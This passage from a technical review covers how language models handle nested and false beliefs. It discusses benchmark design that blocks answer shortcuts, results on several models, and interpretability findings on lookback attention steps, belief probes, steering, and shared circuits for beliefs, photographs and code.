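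Wilson and colleagues then wrote two stories in which stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing moves from a box to a bush, under a car, into the house and onto a shelf, while five family members come and go. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. Participants chose from seven answers and could reread the story as often as they liked. The 66 people in the analysis answered 80% of five-level questions correctly on two stories from the older test and 17% on the new stories, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

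Some of that drop may have other causes. The new stories have more characters, one of them is considerably longer, and everyone read them after the old ones. To avoid any effect of order, a second experiment gave a new group only the new stories, and they scored 15%. Another group scored 45% after being promised a £10 bonus, encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and given a series of easier questions that started with the innermost character and added one name at a time. The design can't separate the effects of the money, the encouragement and the easier questions. The results do show that people can solve the problems, but rarely without help.

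Even in these stories, two of the eight ways to shorten the five-name chain still give the right answer. Wilson and colleagues could not remove these shortcuts without making the stories much longer.

The way scores change with order can also mislead. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models a published set of two-choice questions with one to seven levels. Accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points per level in the models and 1.7 in people. Hou and colleagues reject the interpretation that the models cope better with nesting, because the gap between mental-state questions and matched control questions changed direction from one level to another. Also, 26 of the 54 models did not reliably beat chance on the simplest control questions, and a model that guesses throughout will score about the same at every level. Guessing doesn't fully explain the smaller decline,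 though, because accuracy also fell less steeply than people's among the 28 models that did beat chance.

### Questions that keep the levels apart

You et al. built their own test set, HOPTOM, by reversing the order in which earlier designers worked. They first decided who would see what and who would know about it, then checked the effective order of each question, and wrote the story last. The plots include secret observation, inattention, lies, honest mistakes and delayed news. There are ten basic structures, each with ten variants that use different names, settings and objects. Each variant exists as a prose story and as a dialogue, which makes 200 texts.

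Each text has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. It also has four control questions at orders two to five, in which some levels collapse or the answer matches that of a simpler question. The fourth-order controls in the prose stories have a mean effective order of 2.70, so even the controls separate the levels better than HI-TOM does. Respondents write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

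The table gives the share of certified questions that four commercial models answered correctly in September 2026, without extended reasoning.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
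| Mean | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

These are poor scores for such recent models, although letting the models reason at length first raises the fourth-order mean to 60.5%. Scores generally fall as the order rises, but two models do better at third order than at second, and two do better at fifth than at fourth. The 200 questions in each column come from only ten underlying structures, so one or two unusually easy plots could produce these exceptions.

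More specifically, You et al. suggest that the rise at fifth order occurs because the innermost belief tends to depend on an early event, so naming an early place may be enough. In all certified questions, the supporting events get earlier from the outermost name to the innermost.

Another shortcut is to start from the cake's real location and go back one move for each name in the question. This gives the correct answers for Ann (drawer), for Ann and Ben (box) and for the full chain (tin), without considering who saw what. It fails on other questions, such as the one about Carl alone, where it gives "drawer" but the correct answer is "box". HOPTOM mixes in other events to make this kind of counting less reliable. Full effective order guarantees that the levels depend on different events, but the HOPTOM paper acknowledges that it does not establish the minimum computation a respondent uses.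 A respondent may still find the right event in some other way.

Results from two open models give the clearest sign of how much shortcuts contribute. You et al. split the certified questions above first order by whether the answer matches that of a shorter prefix, the outermost or innermost character's own belief, or the facts. When the answer matched at least one of these, Gemma 4 31B got 64% right and Qwen3-32B got 56%. When it matched none, both got 10%.

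Similarly, these two models did clearly better on the controls than on certified questions at orders two to four. GPT-6 Sol had a smaller advantage on the controls at fourth order, and the other three commercial models did badly on both kinds of question. So shortcuts can't be the only difference between HOPTOM and easier tests. A simpler question about the same events may not help a model that can't work out from the story who was deceived or who was not paying attention.

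People also found the questions hard in a small pilot. Twenty adults from a Chinese online panel read three of the stories and answered all nine questions on each. They got 58.3% of the certified questions right at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They did better on the fourth-order controls, getting 41.7% right.

Participants in the pilot could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. The participants answered only 58.3% of questions about a single character's belief correctly, so memory was clearly part of the difficulty. Each percentage is also based on only 60 answers, so 6.7% means four correct answers. The pilot therefore can't be used to rank people against models. The gap between scores on control and certified questions is more informative, because the same people answered both under the same conditions.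 It also agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found when participants could reread.

### The effect of answer options

Scores on HOPTOM also depend heavily on the answer format. You et al. gave the four commercial models the 900 prose-story questions again, this time with seven options: the correct answer, five other states mentioned in the story, and "I don't know". Scores rose from 34.0% to 92.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 34.2% to 44.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 55.4% to 58.3% for GPT-6 Sol, but fell from 36.2% to 30.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

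Claude's jump from 34% on open-ended questions to 92% with a list of options is hard to interpret. A list can help a model rule out wrong answers without working through the nesting. But the wrong options can include the real location and the answers to shorter prefixes, which a model that skips levels would choose, and Claude still reached 89.2% on the certified questions. Claude may be able to track these beliefs but fail to show it in the open format, or it may be unusually good at exploiting the list. You et al. examined the internals of only the two open models, which gained about 12 points each and seemed to do so partly by elimination, so the cause of Claude's improvement is unknown. They treat the open-ended scores as the main result, which is the more cautious choice, but neither of Claude's scores alone measures its nested reasoning.

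### Choosing questions for work on mechanisms

These problems matter even more for studies of a network's internals than for leaderboards. Suppose a researcher compares first- and second-order questions about stories in which Ann and Ben openly watch every move of a cake together. Both questions depend on the same event and have the same answer. Patching is likely to pick out the same components for both, a subspace found with one will probably work on the other, and the answers may well form in the same layers. A shared representation would produce these results, but so would a model that ignores one of the names in the second-order question. The supposed second-order circuit may be a first-order circuit, or one that only tracks where the cake actually is.

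Collapsed questions mostly bias results toward the shared accounts, because they make different orders look alike inside the network. They also don't require a recursive or order-specific circuit, so a study that uses them and finds neither has not ruled them out.

A better set would use questions with full effective order, where the correct answer differs from the answer to every shorter prefix, the innermost character's own belief, and the real location. It would also vary when the deciding event happens, so that a model couldn't find the answer by counting back through the story. However, researchers need correct answers to study, and current models may give too few. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, the two models whose internals You and colleagues examined, correctly answer only a tenth of the certified questions that exclude the obvious shortcuts, and some of those correct answers may be luck.

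Researchers can screen out luck by asking each question about two versions of a story that differ in a single fact. If Ann sees Ben wave to Carl at the window, she no longer thinks that Ben failed to notice him, and the answer to the third-order question changes from "tin" to "box". A model that gets both versions right is much less likely to have guessed or counted moves. Fewer answers would pass this check. Researchers also cannot patch GPT-6 Sol, the model with the best open-ended scores on such questions, because it is closed.

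## How does a model look up what one character believes?

Most accounts of nested belief build on a simpler step, finding what a single character believes. The most detailed study of that step is *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which traces the path from story to answer inside three open models. The path consists of a few attention steps of the same kind, called lookbacks.

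### Stories about bottles and cups

Prakash and colleagues wrote their own test set, CausalToM, because they needed stories that models reliably answer questions about correctly and that still make sense when one detail is changed. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes each container holds, the correct answer is "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup, because nothing suggests that he saw Carla fill it. Another version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, so the correct answer for the cup becomes "coffee".

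The set is easier than a false-belief task in two ways. First, the prompt states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the models don't have to supply this rule themselves. Second, no character is ever mistaken, because no one swaps the contents of a container. Each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it.

Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models, and only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom.

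| Model | Without visibility sentences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Steele and colleagues studied, scored 95% without the visibility sentences and 72% with them. Each experiment on the three chosen models used 80 pairs of stories, drawn from cases the model answered correctly.

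### From two names to one word

As the network processes the story, it attaches an ordering ID to each important word, which encodes whether the word is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second. The ID does not depend on the word itself, so if David replaced Bob, he would get the same ID.

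In a lookback, the network copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head copies the payload to the later token. The head computes a query *q* from the later token and a key *k* from each earlier one, then gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(*q·k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in each vector. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, so a match produces a large dot product and the token holding the payload gets most of the weight.

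For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the steps are these:

1. While reading the story, the network stores the IDs "first character" and "first object" at the word "beer", together with the ID "first drink". At "coffee" it stores the three second IDs.
2. In the question, the words "Bob" and "bottle" pick up the IDs "first character" and "first object". Both IDs then move to the last token, the colon after "Answer".
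3. In the **binding lookback**, that pair of IDs matches the pair stored at "beer". Attention brings back the ID "first drink", but not yet the word.
4. In the **answer lookback**, "first drink" serves as a new pointer. It matches the same ID at "beer", and this time attention brings back the word itself.

The word then fills what Steele and colleagues call the value slot.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that storing addresses beside contents helps the model prepare for many possible questions at once. So for first-order questions, these models seem to use something much like the compact shared record described earlier.

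### How the swaps reveal the IDs

The best evidence for ordering IDs is a swap that makes the model give an answer that is wrong in both runs. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In a second run, Carla and her cup come first in the story and both drinks are new. The answer to the same question is then "tea", the first drink in that story.

Prakash and colleagues copy the vector at the last token from the second run into the first. If the vector already contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the ID "first drink", the model should fetch the first drink of the original story and answer "beer". In Llama-3-70B, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. The answer lookback therefore happens between layers 52 and 56. The paper gives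 an exact figure only for the swaps after layer 56 and plots the other results as curves across the layers.

Another swap shows where the model stores the IDs. Reversing the order of the story's two sentences changes the IDs at "beer" and "coffee" but not the words themselves. Prakash and colleagues copied the vectors at both words from the reversed story to the same words in the original. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when the swap was made between layers 33 and 38.

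They also swapped the IDs at the words for the characters and objects. This changed the answer between layers 20 and 34, but only if they kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both changed, so they still matched and led to the original answer. This is the result expected from a lookback, since the address and the pointer are copied from the same source.

| Information | Token that holds it | Layers (of 80) in Llama-3-70B |
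|---|---|---|
| IDs of the characters and objects | Their own words in the story | 20–34 |
| Those IDs, with the ID of the drink | The drink | 33–38 |
| ID of the correct drink | Last token | 34–52 |
| The correct word | Last token | After 56 |

In Llama-3-70B, the swaps also worked when the researchers replaced only a small subspace of the vector. In the other two models, they swapped only whole vectors and found the same sequence of steps.

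Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories that does include false beliefs. Llama-3-70B again held the ID of the answer at the last token from layer 33 to 51, and the answer itself after layer 59. This evidence is more limited because changing one detail of a BigToM story often makes the rest incoherent.

The BigToM experiments also showed that the last token held the same kind of ID at similar layers in BigToM and CausalToM stories, but in markedly different subspaces. A subspace found on CausalToM could therefore fail on BigToM even though the network takes the same steps in both. Studies of cross-order transfer could have the same problem between first- and second-order questions.

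### When one character can see another

The two lookbacks described so far aren't enough for the model to answer a question about Bob's belief when he has watched Carla fill the cup. The question supplies the IDs "first character" and "second object", but no drink in the story has that pair. The model needs another step to connect Bob to what Carla did.

Prakash and colleagues call this step the **visibility lookback**. In their account, the network creates a visibility ID at the sentence describing who can observe whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer. When the two match, attention retrieves information about the observed character.

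To test this, they paired stories in which the character in the question could not see the other's action with stories in which he could. They then replaced vectors from the first kind of story with vectors from the second, looking for replacements that changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. In Llama-3-70B, replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, neither replacement was enough alone, but replacing both sets worked at every layer from 10 onward.

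A lookback would explain the gap, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves two copies that no longer match, so the model retrieves nothing. However, a gradual transfer would also produce a gap. If several heads carried parts of the information forward between layers 24 and 31, a swap at either end alone would replace only some of the parts, while a swap at both ends would replace them all. The evidence for this step is therefore weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback, where the model outputs the specific wrong word that a lookback predicts.

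It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. The payload could be Carla's ordering ID. To answer what Bob believes is in the cup, the model would then search for "second character" and "second object" and find "coffee". But with only two characters, a simpler signal would work equally well, such as a mark that Bob knows everything in the story.

Prakash and colleagues tried to settle this by stopping the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restoring its attention one layer at a time. Swaps became less effective, and the loss persisted beyond layer 15, by which point the characters' IDs are in place. The visibility sentence therefore draws further information from the earlier text. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ID, but the experiment gives better evidence for the source of the information than for its content.

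A third character would help, because "Bob can see Carla" would then differ from "Bob can see everyone". Prakash and colleagues wrote stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, but none of the three models they tested consistently solved the version with visibility sentences. They could therefore study only the version without visibility sentences, using Qwen2.5-14B, and found that the binding and answer lookbacks worked as before.

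### What earlier probes found

Before this work, researchers mainly asked whether a character's belief could be decoded at all. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) was an early paper to report that it could, using BigToM stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Each story ends with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. If Noor missed the swap, the reader knows this statement is true, but she would think it false.

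Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last-token output of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads outside the first few layers predicted whether the statement was true for the reader. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether it was true for Noor, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

They then tried to change the model's answers by shifting the activations of the most informative heads along the directions the probes had found. The table gives the share of correct answers to questions about what the main character believes. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

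| Model and intervention | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, toward "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, toward "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, toward "true for the character, false for the reader" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

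Pushing the model along the direction for the character's own belief had almost no effect, although probes could decode her belief from it. Only the direction that contrasted her belief with the reader's made a large difference. That direction favours answers on which the two disagree, so it should help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones even if the model tracks beliefs no better than before. This bias could account for most of the effect in DeepSeek, where the score for getting both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose by only one point. In Mistral that score nearly doubled, which a simple bias toward disagreement can't explain.

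Both models had 7 billion parameters and are old and weak by current standards. The result also doesn't show how the network derives a character's belief from the story.

### Two layer profiles

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on a larger scale, also with BigToM. They probed the residual stream instead of individual heads, in six versions of Llama-2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and six of Pythia with 70 million to 12 billion.

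Probes could detect whether a statement was true for the reader starting in the first layers, and their accuracy soon approached 100%. Even in the smallest Pythia model, it reached 95%. They could detect whether the statement was true for the character only from the intermediate layers onward, and less reliably. The best probes reached about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in the largest Pythia, compared with 50% for chance. Additional training to follow instructions or chat raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the smaller models but made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

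The design of the stories may account for much of this difference. In BigToM, a statement is true for the reader if it describes the situation after the change, which a small network might detect from the wording. The statement has the same label for Noor as for the reader if she saw the swap, and the opposite label if she missed it. A linear probe can't sort all four cases by adding up whether the statement is true for the reader and whether Noor saw the swap, so high accuracy suggests that the network has already combined these two facts. It makes sense that this takes more layers.

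In the earliest layers, probes for the character's belief did worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because when they trained the probes for one Llama-2 model for fewer than ten rounds, the probes scored at chance. Zhu and colleagues had run into the same problem and set every accuracy below 50% to 50%. We therefore can't infer anything from the dip about how early layers process beliefs.

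Bortoletto and colleagues also ran two checks on the probes. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not succeeding just because they had thousands of adjustable weights. When they reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, the probes kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions. Neither check rules out that the probes relied on a misleading cue correlated with the true labels, because shuffling destroys that correlation too.

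The probes were also sensitive to wording. Accuracy for the character's belief generally fell when the prompt included ten random tokens before the statement, included an unrelated statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when the story spelled out what the character believed at first. Accuracy for the reader's view stayed high throughout, at around 95% even with the unrelated statement. The probes' sensitivity to wording makes it harder to compare first-order and second-order results, because the questions differ in wording as well as nesting, and either difference could lower accuracy at second order.

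Finally, Bortoletto and colleagues steered the models with a simpler method. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, then added a multiple of that average to the residual stream while the model answered. They computed the average from questions where the model had to work out a character's belief from what the character saw, but adding it also helped on harder questions, where the model had to infer the belief from the character's behaviour. On these harder questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model went from answering both versions of a story correctly 31% of the time to 87%.

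Those gains are probably upper limits, because the appendix to Bortoletto and colleagues' paper lists different settings for different scores of the same model. For the smallest Llama-2, for instance, the best true-belief score came from intervening at layer 11 and the best false-belief score from intervening at layer 31, so no single intervention produced both.

### Could one lookback feed another?

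In the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe, the binding lookback fetches an ID, which the answer lookback then uses as its pointer. If their guess about the visibility lookback is right, it supplies a character's ID to the binding lookback in the same way. These models can therefore chain lookbacks within a single forward pass. But each lookback in the chain has a different function, whereas a recursive circuit would have to perform the same function more than once. For "Ann thinks Ben thinks", the result of one visibility lookback would have to become the pointer for another.

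Suppose a third worker, Dana, joins Bob and Carla. Dana can observe Bob, Bob can observe Carla, and the question is what Dana believes Bob believes is in the cup. One visibility lookback could lead from Dana to Bob and the next from Bob to Carla. The binding lookback would then find what Carla put in the cup, and the model would answer "coffee".

That answer is correct only if Dana knows that Bob was watching Carla. If she doesn't, she has no reason to think he knows about the coffee, but the chain still leads to "coffee" because it follows what Bob really saw. In the cake story, such a chain would make the same mistake as the faulty lookup described earlier and answer "box", Carl's own belief.

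To avoid it, the second lookback would have to search Dana's version of who can see whom. Its pointer would need to represent something like "Bob, according to Dana", and the network would need to have stored visibility facts under matching addresses. The payload that Prakash and colleagues propose is a single character's ID, which doesn't contain enough information for this.

The binding lookback would need more information in its address too. In CausalToM, each container gets one drink, so the character and the container are enough to identify the drink. Ann has seen the cake in three places, and the IDs for Ann and the cake would match all three. The network would also have to mark the last event, or the last event that Ann thinks Ben saw.

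Timing is another constraint. In Llama-3-70B, the visibility lookback takes place between layers 24 and 31, and the ID of the drink is already at the last token by layer 34, which leaves little room for a second visibility lookback. When a question needs more lookups, the later steps could move to later layers, and there is some room for this because the answer lookback doesn't begin until about layer 52. Alternatively, the network could link the visibility sentences to one another while it reads the story, before the question arrives. The first possibility predicts a delay for each added name, and the patching of third-order questions by You and colleagues can help check this.

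None of these experiments tested for a second visibility lookback, because all of their questions concern what one character believes about the world. The stories with three characters came closest, but the models failed on those even without nested beliefs. But the three models that Prakash and colleagues examined date from 2024. A newer open model that could handle three characters would let researchers identify the payload of the first visibility lookback and then look for a second.

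## What keeps a belief apart from reality, and is it specific to beliefs?

The stories about bottles and cups involve no false beliefs. False beliefs are harder because the model has to keep two answers available, what the character believes and what is true, and give the one that fits the question. Steele and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that keep these answers separate. Their texts were as short as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" or "In fact the cup is" with "red".

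They ran this experiment mainly on base models (models trained only to continue text) from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. Such models tend to repeat the last colour they read, so the researchers put the two sentences in random order and began each prompt with a few worked examples, phrased differently from the test items.

### One slot for beliefs and facts

Steele and colleagues first used DAS to find a small subspace that controls the answer about Anna's belief. They then made the same swap while the model was answering the question about reality. Suppose the donor text has a green cup. The answer about reality should stay "red" if the subspace specifically holds Anna's belief, but if it holds whatever colour the model is about to report, that answer should change to "green" too.

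The swap changed the answer about reality almost as readily as the answer about belief. With the effect of a random subspace subtracted, its effect on the reality answer was 95% of its effect on the belief answer in Qwen2.5-14B and 89% in both Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. A subspace trained on reality also changed the answer about belief, with 85% of its effect on the reality answer in OLMo-2. The result held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-14B it held when the texts named materials instead of colours.

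This subspace is the value slot, and it largely lacks the belief-or-reality label that a probe could read at the same word. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered both questions accurately enough in all five samples of test items. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models did so in only one of the five, although the transfer varied little.

### Choosing which version to read

If beliefs and facts share a slot, something else must determine which one fills it. Steele and colleagues found the mechanism that makes this choice at the last token of the question. They used a swap designed to separate the choice between belief and fact from the colour itself.

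Suppose the model has read that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and now has to continue "The cup is". Without a cue, it usually answers "red". The experiment runs the model on a donor text in which, for instance, someone believes a bowl is green, and copies a small component of the model's state from that run into the last token of the cup text. If the component carries a colour, the answer should become "green". If it makes later layers read the believed version, the answer should become "blue", which appears nowhere in the donor text.

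In every case, the answer became the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the donor's colour. A component taken from a statement about reality did the opposite, changing an answer about Anna's belief to the cup's true colour. This held in all the models tested.

The two routers are also largely separate. When Steele and colleagues applied the belief router where the reality router was needed, or the reverse, the effect was at most 28% of the correct router's effect. They had set a 30% limit before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. The Qwen results are close enough to that limit to leave some doubt, but in the other two families the wrong router had an effect of 1% or less.

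The researchers also checked whether the model relies on the routers in an ordinary run. They removed each one without using a donor text, replacing *h* with *h − P(h)*.

| Model | Question | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

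Removing the other question's router, or a random subspace of the same size, had little effect. The wrong answers also tended to match the competing version, so the model could still produce a colour but read out the wrong one. This was also true for reality, which these models need a router to report when the text also contains a conflicting belief, even though reality may be the usual answer to a bare question.

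The removal results are especially useful because one check on the swaps failed. Copying the belief component into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. In Mistral, the answer stayed the same 67% of the time, barely more often than with a random component (63%). Steele and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen to donor texts that put the model in a slightly unnatural state. Removal needs no donor text, so it avoids this problem.

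### Beliefs the text states and beliefs the model infers

So far the text has stated what Anna believes. In most theory-of-mind questions, including those about the cake, the model has to infer the belief from what a character saw. Steele and colleagues tested this with texts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue.

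Inferred beliefs used much the same slot as stated ones. In the base models, a subspace trained on either kind kept 74% to 97% of its original effect when used to control the other. However, the eight-dimensional subspaces for the two kinds shared only about three dimensions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions, the subspace for stated beliefs kept only 47% of its effect when applied to inferred ones, while the subspace for inferred beliefs kept 89% when applied to stated ones.

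Inferred and stated beliefs reach the slot differently. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the inferred belief switched to the other colour in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the text already stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what changed none of Qwen's answers and 5% of Mistral's. The experiment shows that inferred beliefs depend on visibility, but because it edits only the text, it does not show which components of the network are responsible. The lookbacks described in the previous section are the obvious candidates.

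A small test on GPT-4o-mini combined what the text says a character believes with what the character sees. After reading the character's belief about an object's colour, the model read that someone had painted the object another colour. The model reported the new colour in 91% of cases if the character saw this happen, and kept the stated colour in 84% if the character didn't. When the text repeated the original belief after the painting, the model always reported the original colour, so it doesn't simply favour what a character saw over what the text says they believe. The test used 80 items and measured only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the same slot is involved.

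### Photographs and Python lists

The router separates belief from reality, but it may not be specific to beliefs. A photograph can also be out of date, and a model can only say what it shows by ignoring what has changed since. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik used such photographs to test whether young children's difficulty with false beliefs extends to representations that involve no mind. Neuroscientists later found that a region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more strongly to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs with the same outdated content.

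Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made the same comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added computer code:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob drives it to Juniper Lane, either after she has gone or while she watches. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck before or after Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
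- **Python.** A program creates a list `b` from a list `a` and then changes an item in `a`. If the program wrote `b = a.copy()`, then `b` keeps the old item. If it wrote `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` has the new item. What is in `b`?

In each task, the question is about something that may have diverged from the current state of the world. To find attention heads that carry information about whether it has, the researchers paired prompts that differ in divergence but have the same correct answer. In one pair, the answer to both prompts is Elm Avenue. In the first story, the truck starts there and Alice misses the move. In the second, it starts on Juniper Lane and she watches Bob drive it to Elm Avenue.

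They then copied the output of one head at the last token from the story with the outdated belief into the other story. If the head carries the answer, the model's answer should stay the same. If it signals that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift toward the truck's first location, Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer in both stories.

In the belief stories, the heads with the clearest effects of this kind were in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. To find heads that carry the answer, Sahin and colleagues swapped the two locations while keeping divergence fixed. Those heads were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When divergence and answer both changed, the sum of each head's two separate effects closely predicted its combined effect, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. This suggests that the model first registers the divergence and then retrieves the place. The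 same order appeared in a second model, Gemma-2-27B.

The model used similar heads for all three tasks. Sahin and colleagues measured each head's effect on divergence in each task and correlated these effects between tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and Python, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. The effects for belief were thus more like those for Python than those for photographs, which would be surprising if the model had special machinery for minds.

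Similar profiles could still reflect different signals, so the researchers also tried to transfer the signal from one task to another. For each of 22 heads that were important for divergence in the belief stories, they computed a direction, the difference between the head's average outputs on outdated and up-to-date prompts. They then added these directions while the model worked on another task. The table gives the resulting shift toward the alternative answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by directions from that task itself.

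| Source of the directions | Belief questions | Photograph questions | Python questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python programs | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than directions from beliefs did. Transfer to photographs and code was clearly weaker, possibly because the researchers had picked the heads for their effect on beliefs, and the other two tasks may depend partly on other heads. Whatever the reason, the table supports a shared component better than one identical mechanism for all three tasks.

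### Does the divergence signal point to the answer?

Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal works as a pointer that determines whether the retrieval heads look up the old value or the current one. When they added a divergence direction to the residual stream after layer 41, 26 retrieval heads in later layers shifted their attention from the truck's current location to its old one. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect.

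The answers changed much less than the attention. Adding the direction to stories in which Alice had seen the move made the model name the old location in 31% of cases. Subtracting it from stories in which she had missed the move made the model name the new location in only 5%. The researchers then restored the retrieval heads' original queries and left the rest of the change in place. Beyond the effect seen with control heads, this undid 16% of the shift in the model's preference in false-belief stories and 51% in true-belief stories. The pointer therefore explains at most part of the effect, and much of the signal must reach the answer by some other route.

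In the stories, an outdated belief always matches the first location and an up-to-date belief the second, so the heads might simply track position rather than divergence. To test this, the researchers used 40 pairs of Python programs for each direction of the swap, placing the correct answer at exactly the same point in both programs of a pair. The heads' effects were 89% to 99% as large as without this matching, so position can't be the whole explanation.

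Another set of programs changed one item in the original list, then asked about a different item in the copy, one that still matched the original. The divergence heads' outputs reflected whether the list was an outdated copy and hardly depended on whether the item in question was out of date. If the same holds for people's beliefs, the heads' outputs may reflect that Alice has missed something, even when what she missed doesn't affect the question. This evidence is only suggestive, because in these programs the outputs tracked the item's position more closely than they tracked divergence.

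### Paintings, yesterdays and hypotheticals

Language describes many versions of the facts besides beliefs and photographs. A flower that is red in reality can be purple in a painting or have been green yesterday. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tested whether a single router serves these cases too. Its title comes from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that sentences about beliefs, pictures, other times and hypotheses all perform the same operation, opening a "mental space". Formal semantics treats them separately because they follow different logical rules.

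The researchers trained a subspace to control the answer in one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and then applied it unchanged to the others. They converted the share of answers that changed into an index:

*index = (share changed in other contexts − share changed by a random subspace) / (share changed in the original context − share changed by a random subspace)*

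An index of 0 means no transfer beyond chance, and 1 means the subspace works as well elsewhere as it does where it was trained. An index of 0.7 or more, a threshold set in advance, counted as a shared mechanism. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.71 for Falcon3-3B and 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B. For Qwen and Falcon3, at least one of the three training runs fell below 0.7.

Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. In all three models, subspaces transferred between beliefs and hypotheticals at least as well as between other pairs of unrelated contexts. Only painting differed, as its subspace transferred less well to other contexts than the other subspaces did. A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, changing 81% to 90% of answers, compared with about 30% for a random subspace.

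Steele and colleagues point out that this transfer is compatible with the finding that belief and reality have separate routers. The transfer is among contexts that depart from reality, while the separation is between one of those contexts, belief, and reality itself. The researchers leave open whether belief and, say, hypotheticals would also have separate routers under the stricter test used for belief and reality.

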